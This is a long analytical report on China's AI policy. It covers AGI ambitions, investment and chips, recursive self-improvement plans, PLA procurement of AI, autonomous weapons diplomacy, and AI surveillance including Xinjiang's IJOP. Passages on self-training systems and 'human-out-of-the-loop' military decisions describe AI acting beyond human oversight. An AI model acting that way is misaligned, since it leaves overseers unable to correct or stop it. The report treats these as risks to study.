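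Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, explained at Davos in January 2026 why AI Plus leaves out AGI. He said the government does understand the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on getting AI into production and daily life, according to the transcript that Geopolitechs published. Gong was addressing foreigners and had reason to sound reassuring, but his account agrees with what Beijing tells its own officials to do.

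Scientists who believe in AGI have some access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its AI session in April 2025. Qian reports that Zheng thinks an AGI would have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. The new plan's list of promising fields (AI that handles images and sound as well as text, agents, robots and groups of cooperating systems) closely follows what such scientists had already proposed. The shared vocabulary suggests that the leaders listened to them, though Zheng's invitation to lecture does not prove that the leaders agreed.

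Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is possible and only years away. Qian's description fits the record better than either a secret race or indifference. The state pays for several possible routes to AGI and has not committed much to any of them. Some are unusual. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes developers who hope that AGI will emerge from systems trained on a whole city's real activity rather than on text from the internet.

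### What the companies want

Company leaders are much more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie of Z.AI spoke of planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world". ChinaTalk collected these statements in early 2025.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, avoided the ambiguity of the Chinese term in a September 2025 presentation by defining AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities", according to the newsletter High Capacity. He said AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. He had earlier explained Alibaba's interest in commercial terms. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he argued, so machines able to do more than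 80 per cent of what people can do would create the world's largest industry.

Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical development problems. At Davos, Dowson Tong of Tencent objected to imagining "one big supersystem" because businesses need many models for different purposes.

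Some of what companies say about AGI is advertising and may overstate their commitment to it. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.AI, set out his theory of AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. State-backed laboratories have the opposite incentive and may understate their commitment. Qian finds that they present research aimed at AGI as a contribution to AI Plus.

Liang's contact with the leadership has not obviously changed policy. He met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. In its work report that year, the government promised wide use of large models and more AI phones and computers, but did not mention AGI. A Chinese company could still build AGI without the Party leadership having planned it, and the state could then try to take control of the result. The leadership's present lack of urgency therefore offers other countries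 only limited reassurance.

### What money and chips allow

Chinese companies and the state both spend far less on AI than American companies do. ChinaTalk's figures, from early 2025, allow the closest comparisons.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by individual companies | Alibaba: about $17.5 billion a year, planned for three years from early 2025 | In 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
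| Large investment programmes announced in early 2025 | Bank of China: about $28 billion a year for five years, for the whole AI industry | Stargate, a data-centre project: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Computing projects | Industry ministry's 通用人工智能 projects: data centres with 1,024 chips, due by 2025 | Company clusters of 100,000 chips, early 2025 |

Alibaba's plan was the largest AI infrastructure plan a private Chinese company had made, but its yearly cost was less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024. American spending has since risen sharply. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, put total American investment in data centres at about $1 trillion for the fiscal year.

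State money does not close the gap with the United States in AI funding. The enikos.gr article cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of under $8 billion a year. Private funding for AI in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025. The Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more that year, but such money is spread across many industries. The Bank of China's programme, for example, covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft as well as AI models.

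Chinese laboratories can raise much more than they could in early 2025, when ChinaTalk found no major start-up worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek. Forbes valued DeepSeek at between $1 billion and $10 billion at the time. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a single round backed by Tencent. Lack of money is no longer a strong reason to think the leading Chinese laboratories cannot pursue AGI.

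Chips are harder to get. ChinaTalk debated whether China lacked large clusters because it lacked chips or because it lacked belief in AGI. By one estimate the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among many small sites, which favoured lack of belief as the explanation. The position had changed by October 2026, when 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* described Chinese work on AI self-improvement involving 100,000 chips, though not necessarily in one cluster. Chinese companies evidently will use chips on this scale when they can get them.

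Beijing's decisions about chips suggest that reaching AGI soon is not its priority. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, Beijing limited imports to protect China's chip makers, according to Kyle Chan at Brookings. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have a powerful reason to buy every good chip on offer. Beijing instead accepted weaker computing now in return for independence later. Because it gave up something valuable, the decision is some of the best evidence of its priorities.

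Chinese developers have responded by using resources more efficiently. Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said at Davos that the company had built comparable models with 1 per cent of the resources of leading laboratories. The figure is a company's boast, but Chinese developers have published real technical advances.

Efficiency has not kept the best Chinese models level with the best American ones. In December 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro had fallen from fourth in the world to twelfth, partly because Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and research tasks to the index in October. Those tasks are closer to the work that AGI would have to do, so the new ranking is probably more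 relevant.

### Models that train their successors

The Chinese entrepreneur who wrote that comparison also attributes the American lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next. Qian describes this as the dominant theory among leading American companies of how to reach AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has named 2028 as a target for fully automated AI that can build its next version.

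If self-improvement happens mainly in software, the country with the most chips can run more experiments and extend its lead. Many Chinese researchers have favoured a different loop, in which the system predicts the result of an action, takes the action, and adjusts itself based on what happens. Zhang Peng of Z.AI describes this as building a "brain" that understands language and images, and then giving it hands and feet. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese robotics research at Tsinghua University, expects AI to learn first from people, then from a virtual world and finally from the physical one.

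This approach would be slower, because a robot cannot repeat an action as quickly as a program can, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian thinks necessity, government policy and conviction have all shaped it, and that American confidence in software similarly reflects American strengths. Chinese developers do not share a single theory. Z.AI makes coding agents central, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

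A laboratory can also work on self-improvement without using the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, so analysts who search Chinese texts for American terms would have missed both projects.

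In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a plan for AI to improve itself, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the first stage, a system carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses how to improve itself and works out what new experience it needs. At the last stage it keeps refining its methods of improvement. The researchers gave no dates and expected faster progress in software than in robotics or scientific discovery. They also wanted developers to verify updates in secure test environments before using them.

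Z.AI has publicly committed the most money. According to 凤凰网's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026), the two-year plan that Tang Jie announced in July covers long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, complete self-training and safety governance. Days earlier the company had raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, and it intends to spend the money by the end of 2027. In September it assigned about 60 per cent of a further $5 billion fundraising to its next models and a "fully self-training system". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it creates new risks for human oversight.

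The engineering is more modest than the titles suggest. 雷峰网 found that Chinese developers were all automating the tools and systems they use to build AI, but none dared let a model alter its own weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. This automation can still speed up research, but people continue to decide what each new model becomes.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, judges that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The post cites Tencent's chief AI scientist, who called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". On this view, Chinese developers expect machines that do human work, but not a sudden rise to something far beyond human control, which would affect how much danger they see in their own projects. The author offers this as an impression, and Wu's stated goal of superintelligence is a prominent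 exception. Official opinion may be moving as well. Three days before Xi met President Trump in November 2026, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion".

### Signs of a change of course

ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that the sceptics had the better case, but said it would change its view if the state radically centralised resources and changed the tone of its public statements. Some centralisation is already under way. The 15th Five-Year Plan returns decisions about where to build computing capacity to central planners, as the DigiChina forum notes, although this also makes sense as a way to stop waste. Stronger evidence that the state is aiming at artificial general intelligence would be if it took the best chips from many users and gave them to one or two laboratories to train a single model. Lifting the limits on imported chips would also suggest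 that aim.

Secrecy would be another sign that the state is aiming at artificial general intelligence. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models. Yet Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such limits might only protect trade secrets or keep hacking tools away from foreigners. If laboratories also stopped publishing research at home and their senior scientists stopped attending conferences, a state programme would be a more likely explanation.

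A dedicated budget would be the clearest sign that the Chinese state is aiming at AGI. After the 2017 Plan, the government spent only about $300 million on what it promoted as an AI "megaproject", and divided the money among dozens of small research projects. A serious AGI programme would need many times that sum, an accountable official and a deadline. Beijing could hide the budget, but the chips, electricity and engineers it paid for would be harder to hide.

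## Military AI in official plans

The State Council has left its aims for AGI vague, but it has said since 2017 that it wants AI in the armed forces. The official term is intelligentization (智能化), which officials also use for factories and police work. In Chinese military writing, it is the last of three stages of modernization. Mechanization gave the PLA tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization linked them through networks, sensors and shared data. Intelligentization adds AI, which is supposed to interpret the data faster than a human staff could.

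The PLA is working on the second and third stages at once, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of what Chinese military units try to buy. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, says China expects "intelligentized" warfare to be the next revolution in military affairs (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*).

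### The military passages in the plans

The fourth of the 2017 Plan's six "focus tasks" is to bring military and civilian AI closer together. The State Council gave it a single paragraph. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), AI is to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment, and other applications". "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for simulating a battle or campaign.

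The rest of the Plan's paragraph is about moving technology between the civilian and military sectors. The State Council wanted regular contact between universities, companies and arms makers, common technical standards, and civilian researchers in major defence projects. It also wanted military AI put to civilian use. The Plan's goals for 2025 and 2030 list defence, alongside medicine and farming, among the fields that should use AI widely. Neither goal includes a number for defence, and the paragraph on moving technology has no budget or deadline.

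The translators use "military-civilian integration" for the policy that most English writers call military–civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present Chinese term in 2007. Under Xi the emphasis has moved to bringing civilian technology into the PLA and letting civilian companies compete for military contracts.

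The Party now uses the term less. Hope's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* finds it in neither the 14th Five-Year Plan nor the Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th. The Party now prefers to write about an integrated "national strategic system and capabilities", which covers much the same policy.

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers defence in chapters 55 and 56. K. Tristan Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares them with the two previous plans and finds several additions. Chapter 55 now mentions unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources and an "intelligentized" military system. In chapter 56, the planners promise better "green channels", fast routes for advanced civilian technology to reach the PLA. Companies have to qualify as military suppliers, and officials were still trying to simplify the procedure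 in 2025.

On 30 July 2026 Xi led a Politburo study session on defence. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and told the armed forces to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). This closely matches the wording of the five-year plan, so Xi was repeating an aim that the leadership had already approved collectively. He gave no date for achieving it, although he told the PLA to meet its broader goals for its centenary in 2027.

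Xi also said that combat capability was the ultimate test of military modernisation. The Chinese account of the session discusses the Party's control of the armed forces at length ("the gun" must always obey the Party) but does not mention human control of weapons or the risks of military AI. An official summary omits much of what people say at such a meeting, but its drafters chose what lower officials should hear.

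### What the PLA wants AI to do

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element in modern war. Its main theory, "system destruction warfare", is that an army should paralyse its enemy by striking what connects the enemy's forces, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI software combines data from satellites, ships, drones and other sources to help commanders find these weak points and direct strikes against them. The side that does this faster can act before the other understands what is happening.

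Probasco and colleagues looked for signs that PLA units are trying to buy the tools for this. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public notices inviting companies to bid for work) from 2023 and 2024. They had a model translate these, then read a large subset themselves, checking against the Chinese originals. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a follow-up that also draws on PLA purchasing documents, adds examples involving DeepSeek's models. The table gives a selection from both, plus one entry from McFaul and colleagues' study of contracts.

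| Purpose | What PLA units wanted |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Recognition of submarines from sonar data; tracking of ships by combining several kinds of sensor |
| Faster decisions | Prediction of political events from news and other public data; automatic matching of intelligence about the same target |
| Drone swarms | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles; a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of unmanned vehicles |
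| Logistics and navigation | Logistics systems (McFaul and colleagues); forecasts of tides, currents, waves and fog |
| Influence operations | A deepfake system that draws on material in at least ten languages; simulations of how opinions spread online |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Detection and jamming of satellite signals; tools that trace intruders back to their origin |

Many of the requests are aimed at American strengths. US submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan, which helps explain the many requests for underwater sensing. The PLA is interested in decision software partly because its leaders do not trust their own officers' judgement and hope that a machine will compensate for its flaws.

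Most of the requests about targeting concern finding, locating and tracking a target. Few concern later steps, such as assessing the damage after a strike. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, so their findings are weak evidence of how much freedom the PLA would give an armed drone, including freedom to choose whom to kill.

The study has other limits. It leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several purposes. They also did not cite individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. A request shows what a unit wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered a working product or whether soldiers use it.

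Contract awards are a step closer to use. McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is enough for a prototype or some software, but not for a fleet of anything. The total is also tiny beside China's military spending, which outsiders put at several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of awards rose by about a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. (Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so a comparison of full years is impossible.)

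The same records are the best available test of military–civil fusion. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research bodies with defence ties, so the old arms industry still leads. Some of the private companies probably have unreported links to the state.

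Universities also work on military AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors to many weapons. Others covered tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

The PLA also draws on American technology. Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips, and for Chinese models trained on American hardware. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. This dependence is a weakness, but it also lets the PLA benefit from American advances, which complicates the argument that America becomes safer by developing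 AI faster.

### From plans to working forces

Tang takes repeated military aims in a five-year plan as evidence of failure, whereas foreign readers tend to treat such aims as a forecast. In the previous plan, the PLA's leaders called for faster modernisation of "military theory", meaning its thinking about how to fight. They repeat the call in the new plan and add a special programme, which suggests that they were unhappy with the results. Civilian companies have been allowed in principle to join military programmes for years, but the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned in 2019 that progress was slow and had stalled in some regions. The need for green channels also suggests that the ordinary channels do not work well.

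Private companies still face barriers. Many of the notices Probasco and colleagues read accept bids only from companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the most inventive ones. The rule has exceptions, since PLA units have asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, puts much of the blame on the PLA's equipment department, where it finds that price-cutting and personal connections matter more than combat readiness.

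Purges have removed many of the people who should be carrying out the reforms. Hope reports that by late 2025 corruption investigations had shrunk the Central Military Commission to its smallest size in decades. The Pentagon's 2025 report recorded widespread removals of generals and admirals, some previously unreported, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). General Zhang Youxia, then the commission's vice-chairman, complained in November 2025 of duplicated work and "detachment from actual combat". Two months later the defence ministry announced that he was under investigation.

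According to The Washington Times (2025), a US Air Force think tank, drawing partly on an earlier essay by Zhang, found that the PLA had missed reforms it needed to be able to take Taiwan by force in 2027. The PLA also has no recent experience of war. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS report on whether the PLA is ready for battle, takes its title from a Chinese expression for the decay of an army that has been at peace too long.

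Tang nevertheless warns against complacency. The PLA made substantial progress over the past decade despite its inefficiencies, so better execution could bring larger gains than outsiders expect. Xi has backed the new plan with detailed regulations, which leave officers less room to comply only on paper. The purges may also help by showing officers what happens to those who resist.

Recent figures support the view that the PLA keeps getting stronger. James Adams, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China was modernising quickly in every field of warfare, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. Adams put China's missile force at 3,450 in 2025, but he also judged that Chinese leaders were not yet confident their army could carry out a large operation against Taiwan. In December 2026, CBS News reported a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends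 more on military equipment each year than the United States does (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). China is unlikely to run short of money for its military soon. Wuthnow (2024), in *Getting to World Class*, points out that the burden of defence on China is far smaller than it was on the Soviet Union or is on the United States today.

This reply works better for hardware than for AI. A country with a corrupt procurement office can still build missiles, at a higher price. AI for command needs the army, navy and air force to share their data, and officers who understand when the software is likely to be wrong. Purges and rivalry between departments damage these most. China does have the underlying technology. The Pentagon report describes Beijing as catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military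 notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The PLA's ability to use AI is probably well behind Chinese companies' ability to make it. How far behind is hard to tell from outside, and Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes how specialists disagree even about the PLA's general ability to fight a modern war.

A less competent army is not always less dangerous. Probasco and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on decision software could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Officers whose superiors doubt their judgement may find it safer for their careers to follow the software. If a system that analyses foreign news and military movements mistakes an exercise for an attack, such officers would find it hard to overrule it. The PLA also often wants products delivered within three to six months, which is reasonable for a prototype but would leave little time for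 testing if a unit put the product straight into service.

### China's position on autonomous weapons

China has published limits on military AI as well as ambitions for it, mostly in papers for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. In April 2018 its diplomats said that they supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In a working paper that month, they gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

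- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It learns from its surroundings, and its abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

Critics object that this definition is too narrow to restrain anyone. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, a swarm of drones that chooses and attacks its own targets would be allowed as long as its operators could call it back. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked at random, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The PLA would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting such a ban. In 2018, Elsa Kania, who wrote the military part of the 2017 brief on China's AI plan, called the position one of "strategic ambiguity".

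Later papers went somewhat further. In a December 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could set off an arms race, called for humans to keep control of weapons, and urged governments not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In 2022 it proposed classifying autonomous weapons with the five characteristics as unacceptable. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, provided that people could suspend them at any time and that they complied with the laws of war. The definition of acceptable weapons comes closer to a usable rule, but each army would decide for itself what counts as control, and the proposal included no way for other countries to check.

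China endorsed a general, voluntary call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse a more detailed one in Seoul in 2024. Xi and President Trump reached an understanding on human control of military decisions in November 2026 (see "Whether China and the United States would slow down together").

Some Chinese military writers already envisage decisions made without human control. Hope quotes a December 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' own newspaper, in which scholars from two military institutions describe decision-making as "even evolving toward a 'human-out-of-the-loop' model", where machines act without waiting for a person. The scholars were describing a trend in warfare rather than announcing a policy, and they warned that relying too heavily on some technologies could be hard to reverse. Still, the newspaper was evidently willing to publish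 discussion of the idea.

The Party has its own reason to keep people in control of weapons. It is preoccupied with the loyalty of its armed forces, and a weapon that acts without orders is hard to reconcile with absolute Party leadership. This gives some grounds to believe Beijing when it says it wants human control, especially over nuclear weapons and other decisions that could start a war. The Party's concern with loyalty is less reassuring about the battlefield, where radio jamming cuts drones off from their operators and any army is tempted to let them keep operating on their own.

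### Comparable American programmes

The US armed forces want most of what the PLA wants, and in some cases already have it. The American Maven Smart System uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield data. Israel has similar systems called Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine has one called Delta. The Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare had a budget of $226 million in 2026 and would get $54 billion under the proposal for 2027, according to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026). The proposed sum is about a hundred times the value of all the Chinese contracts that McFaul and colleagues could add up. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Chinese total leaves out classified work and major weapons, but it shows either that public records capture little of China's effort or that the American effort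 is about to become much larger.

American planners are also working on swarms. Defense One describes two projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make robots more intelligent and help them form teams and carry out missions, so that a few people can direct many machines. The U.S. military, too, has trouble adopting AI. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that hinder the Pentagon in carrying out its plans.

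The United States does not have a clearly stricter rule on autonomous weapons than China's. The Pentagon's 2023 directive required designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define what was appropriate. American governments have also resisted a binding treaty. China's official position might seem slightly more restrictive on paper, since China accepts that some of these weapons should be banned.

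A military AI programme is weak evidence that China in particular puts dangerous capabilities first, because the United States has one too. The two programmes differ mainly in the political systems around them. American officials have to justify their budgets to Congress, which can refuse them, and journalists and researchers can publish what goes wrong. The PLA answers only to the Party, and outsiders learn about its projects from notices that later disappear. Chinese plans also require civilian ministries, local governments and companies to support defence, though the Pentagon too buys heavily from private technology companies.

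Another difference is that not all the technology the PLA wants is for fighting foreign armies. Probasco and colleagues also found PLA requests for facial and gait recognition, software that recovers deleted data from phones, and portable deepfake systems to use in Tibet. The PLA's main task is external defence, but it has also supplied technology to the police and local officials who watch the population in Tibet.

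## Surveillance, policing and control of information

In the 2017 Plan, the State Council was more open about domestic control than about weapons. In DigiChina's translation, it wrote that AI can give early warning of major events and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". It said this would let officials act first, and that AI would play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

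In a later passage, the State Council set the task of building monitoring, early-warning and control systems that use sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily features. It listed community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism among the urgent uses. According to Schwarck's *Behind the Golden Shield* (2017), shortly after the Plan came out, China's retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, on using AI to predict threats to social order.

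### Protection or repression

Chinese officials describe all this as protection. The Plan's paragraph on police technology also calls for AI to detect unsafe food and warn of earthquakes and floods. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji Jing, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. The article describes police models that look for signs of fraud, such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts, so that officers can warn victims before they send money. It also describes a public earthquake warning service that reaches more than 400 million people. Most of these uses would be popular in any country.

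The Party also has a political reason to want early warning. Bequelin's essay in The Ideas Letter traces this to *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", the belief that society naturally slides into chaos unless somebody regulates it. China's leaders learned from the 1989 protests and the collapse of the Soviet Union to find grievances before they became political challenges. An official who thinks this way sees stopping a protest before it starts as preventing harm.

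Critics reject that comparison because people, unlike floods, have rights. People who gather to complain may have a good reason, and in China they have no independent court to turn to if the police treat them as a danger. The crime figures don't show that the new systems reduced crime, because Ji does not compare places that have them with places that lack them, and crime can fall for many reasons. The disagreement is mostly about who may decide what counts as a threat. In 2017 the State Council listed privacy violations among the risks of AI, but it set no limits on surveillance in the passage where it called for more of it.

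### What the security services are building

RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), by Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei, is the best recent account of the security services' own thinking. It draws on planning documents, writings from the academies that train security officers, and professional journals from the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police), the Ministry of State Security and the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force).

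These sources describe platforms that detect corruption, monitor "sensitive" people and their contacts, and flag possible unrest earlier. The police have the most extensive systems, including profiles that cover the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools for their own work. Rinaldi and Mei call intelligentization a workaround because Xi has centralised political authority over internal security, but the work is still split among police, intelligence, paramilitary and disciplinary bodies. A shared platform lets the leadership see what these bodies are doing without reorganising them.

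Rinaldi and Mei conclude that the new systems shift the Party's weaknesses instead of removing them. A failure or intrusion at a central platform affects everyone who relies on it. Local officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data they send upwards. Acting before anything has happened also produces more false alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few people plan violence. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning it, and that a system correctly flags 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is planning violence. No known system predicts behaviour nearly this well. The police can demand stronger evidence before they act, but then they miss more plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the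 *Journal of Democracy*, argues that no ruler can escape this trade-off, and that in China it has led to cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening.

RAND's method has limits because the researchers chose texts for their relevance, and an officer who writes in a police journal has reason to make a project sound impressive. Purchasing records give a better idea of what police forces are installing. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, the Financial Times reviewed a dozen tenders and found that local authorities were adding vision and language models to old camera networks. An officer can type "woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips. The cameras can also raise an alarm when a crowd forms or when somebody on a bridge seems suicidal. The minister of public security ordered the upgrade in 2024 after a series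 of violent attacks, many by people who were not on any watch list.

The upgrade has been cheap so far. The tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, according to The Insider's *FT: Китайские власти обновляют систему камер слежения*, a Russian summary of the same investigation. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of cameras and networks at about 300 billion yuan.

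Systems that predict unrest are further from routine use. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as soon as an incident begins to develop and improves by reviewing footage of incidents it missed. State and private institutions across China proposed similar systems over the previous year. A patent shows what somebody hopes to build, and police may never use the system.

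### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The best-documented case of harm is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), an algorithmic system that helped officials choose whom to detain in Xinjiang. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, built the platform. The platform's data even include people's electricity use.

Outsiders know how the IJOP works largely because Human Rights Watch, an American campaign group, obtained the police app that connects to it. The group's *China: How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019) explains that its researchers reverse engineered the app to work out what officers had to collect and investigate. Nearly all the behaviour the app flagged was legal. It singled out 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using smartphones and those who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also alerted officers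 when the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, or when the system lost track of somebody's phone.

The app showed what the police were looking for, and a leaked spreadsheet helped to show what happened to the people they found. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the spreadsheet, which lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, with the reason for each detention and the batch in which the IJOP had flagged the person. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

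Other evidence also suggested that the list was authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Video from the same anonymous source had coordinates that placed it inside a known detention complex. A search of published court verdicts for 20 detainees with listed crimes found nothing, though the database is far from complete. About a tenth of the people on the list were there for "terrorism" or "extremism", and officials did not accuse even these people of any violent act.

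It is harder to say how much of the harm the software caused. Officials, not the IJOP, decided whom to detain. One of them told Human Rights Watch that after local quotas came in, "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Quotas like these would have filled the camps without any software. The same official said staff later had so many alerts to check that they coached villagers through the answers and filled in the forms. The IJOP made it easier to find a pretext for detaining almost anybody, but it does not seem to have made the police more precise, despite the authorities' claims.

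The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to the UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province*. China replied that the assessment "wantonly smears and slanders China", WorldECR (2022) reports. The IJOP may also have spread beyond Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 purchasing document for a 281 million yuan IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the police there use it.

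### Content rules for generative AI

The authorities also control what AI systems may tell the public. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require providers to respect "core socialist values", as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) explains. The official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers must also avoid generating anything the authorities prohibit. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a safety assessment and must be listed in a government register.

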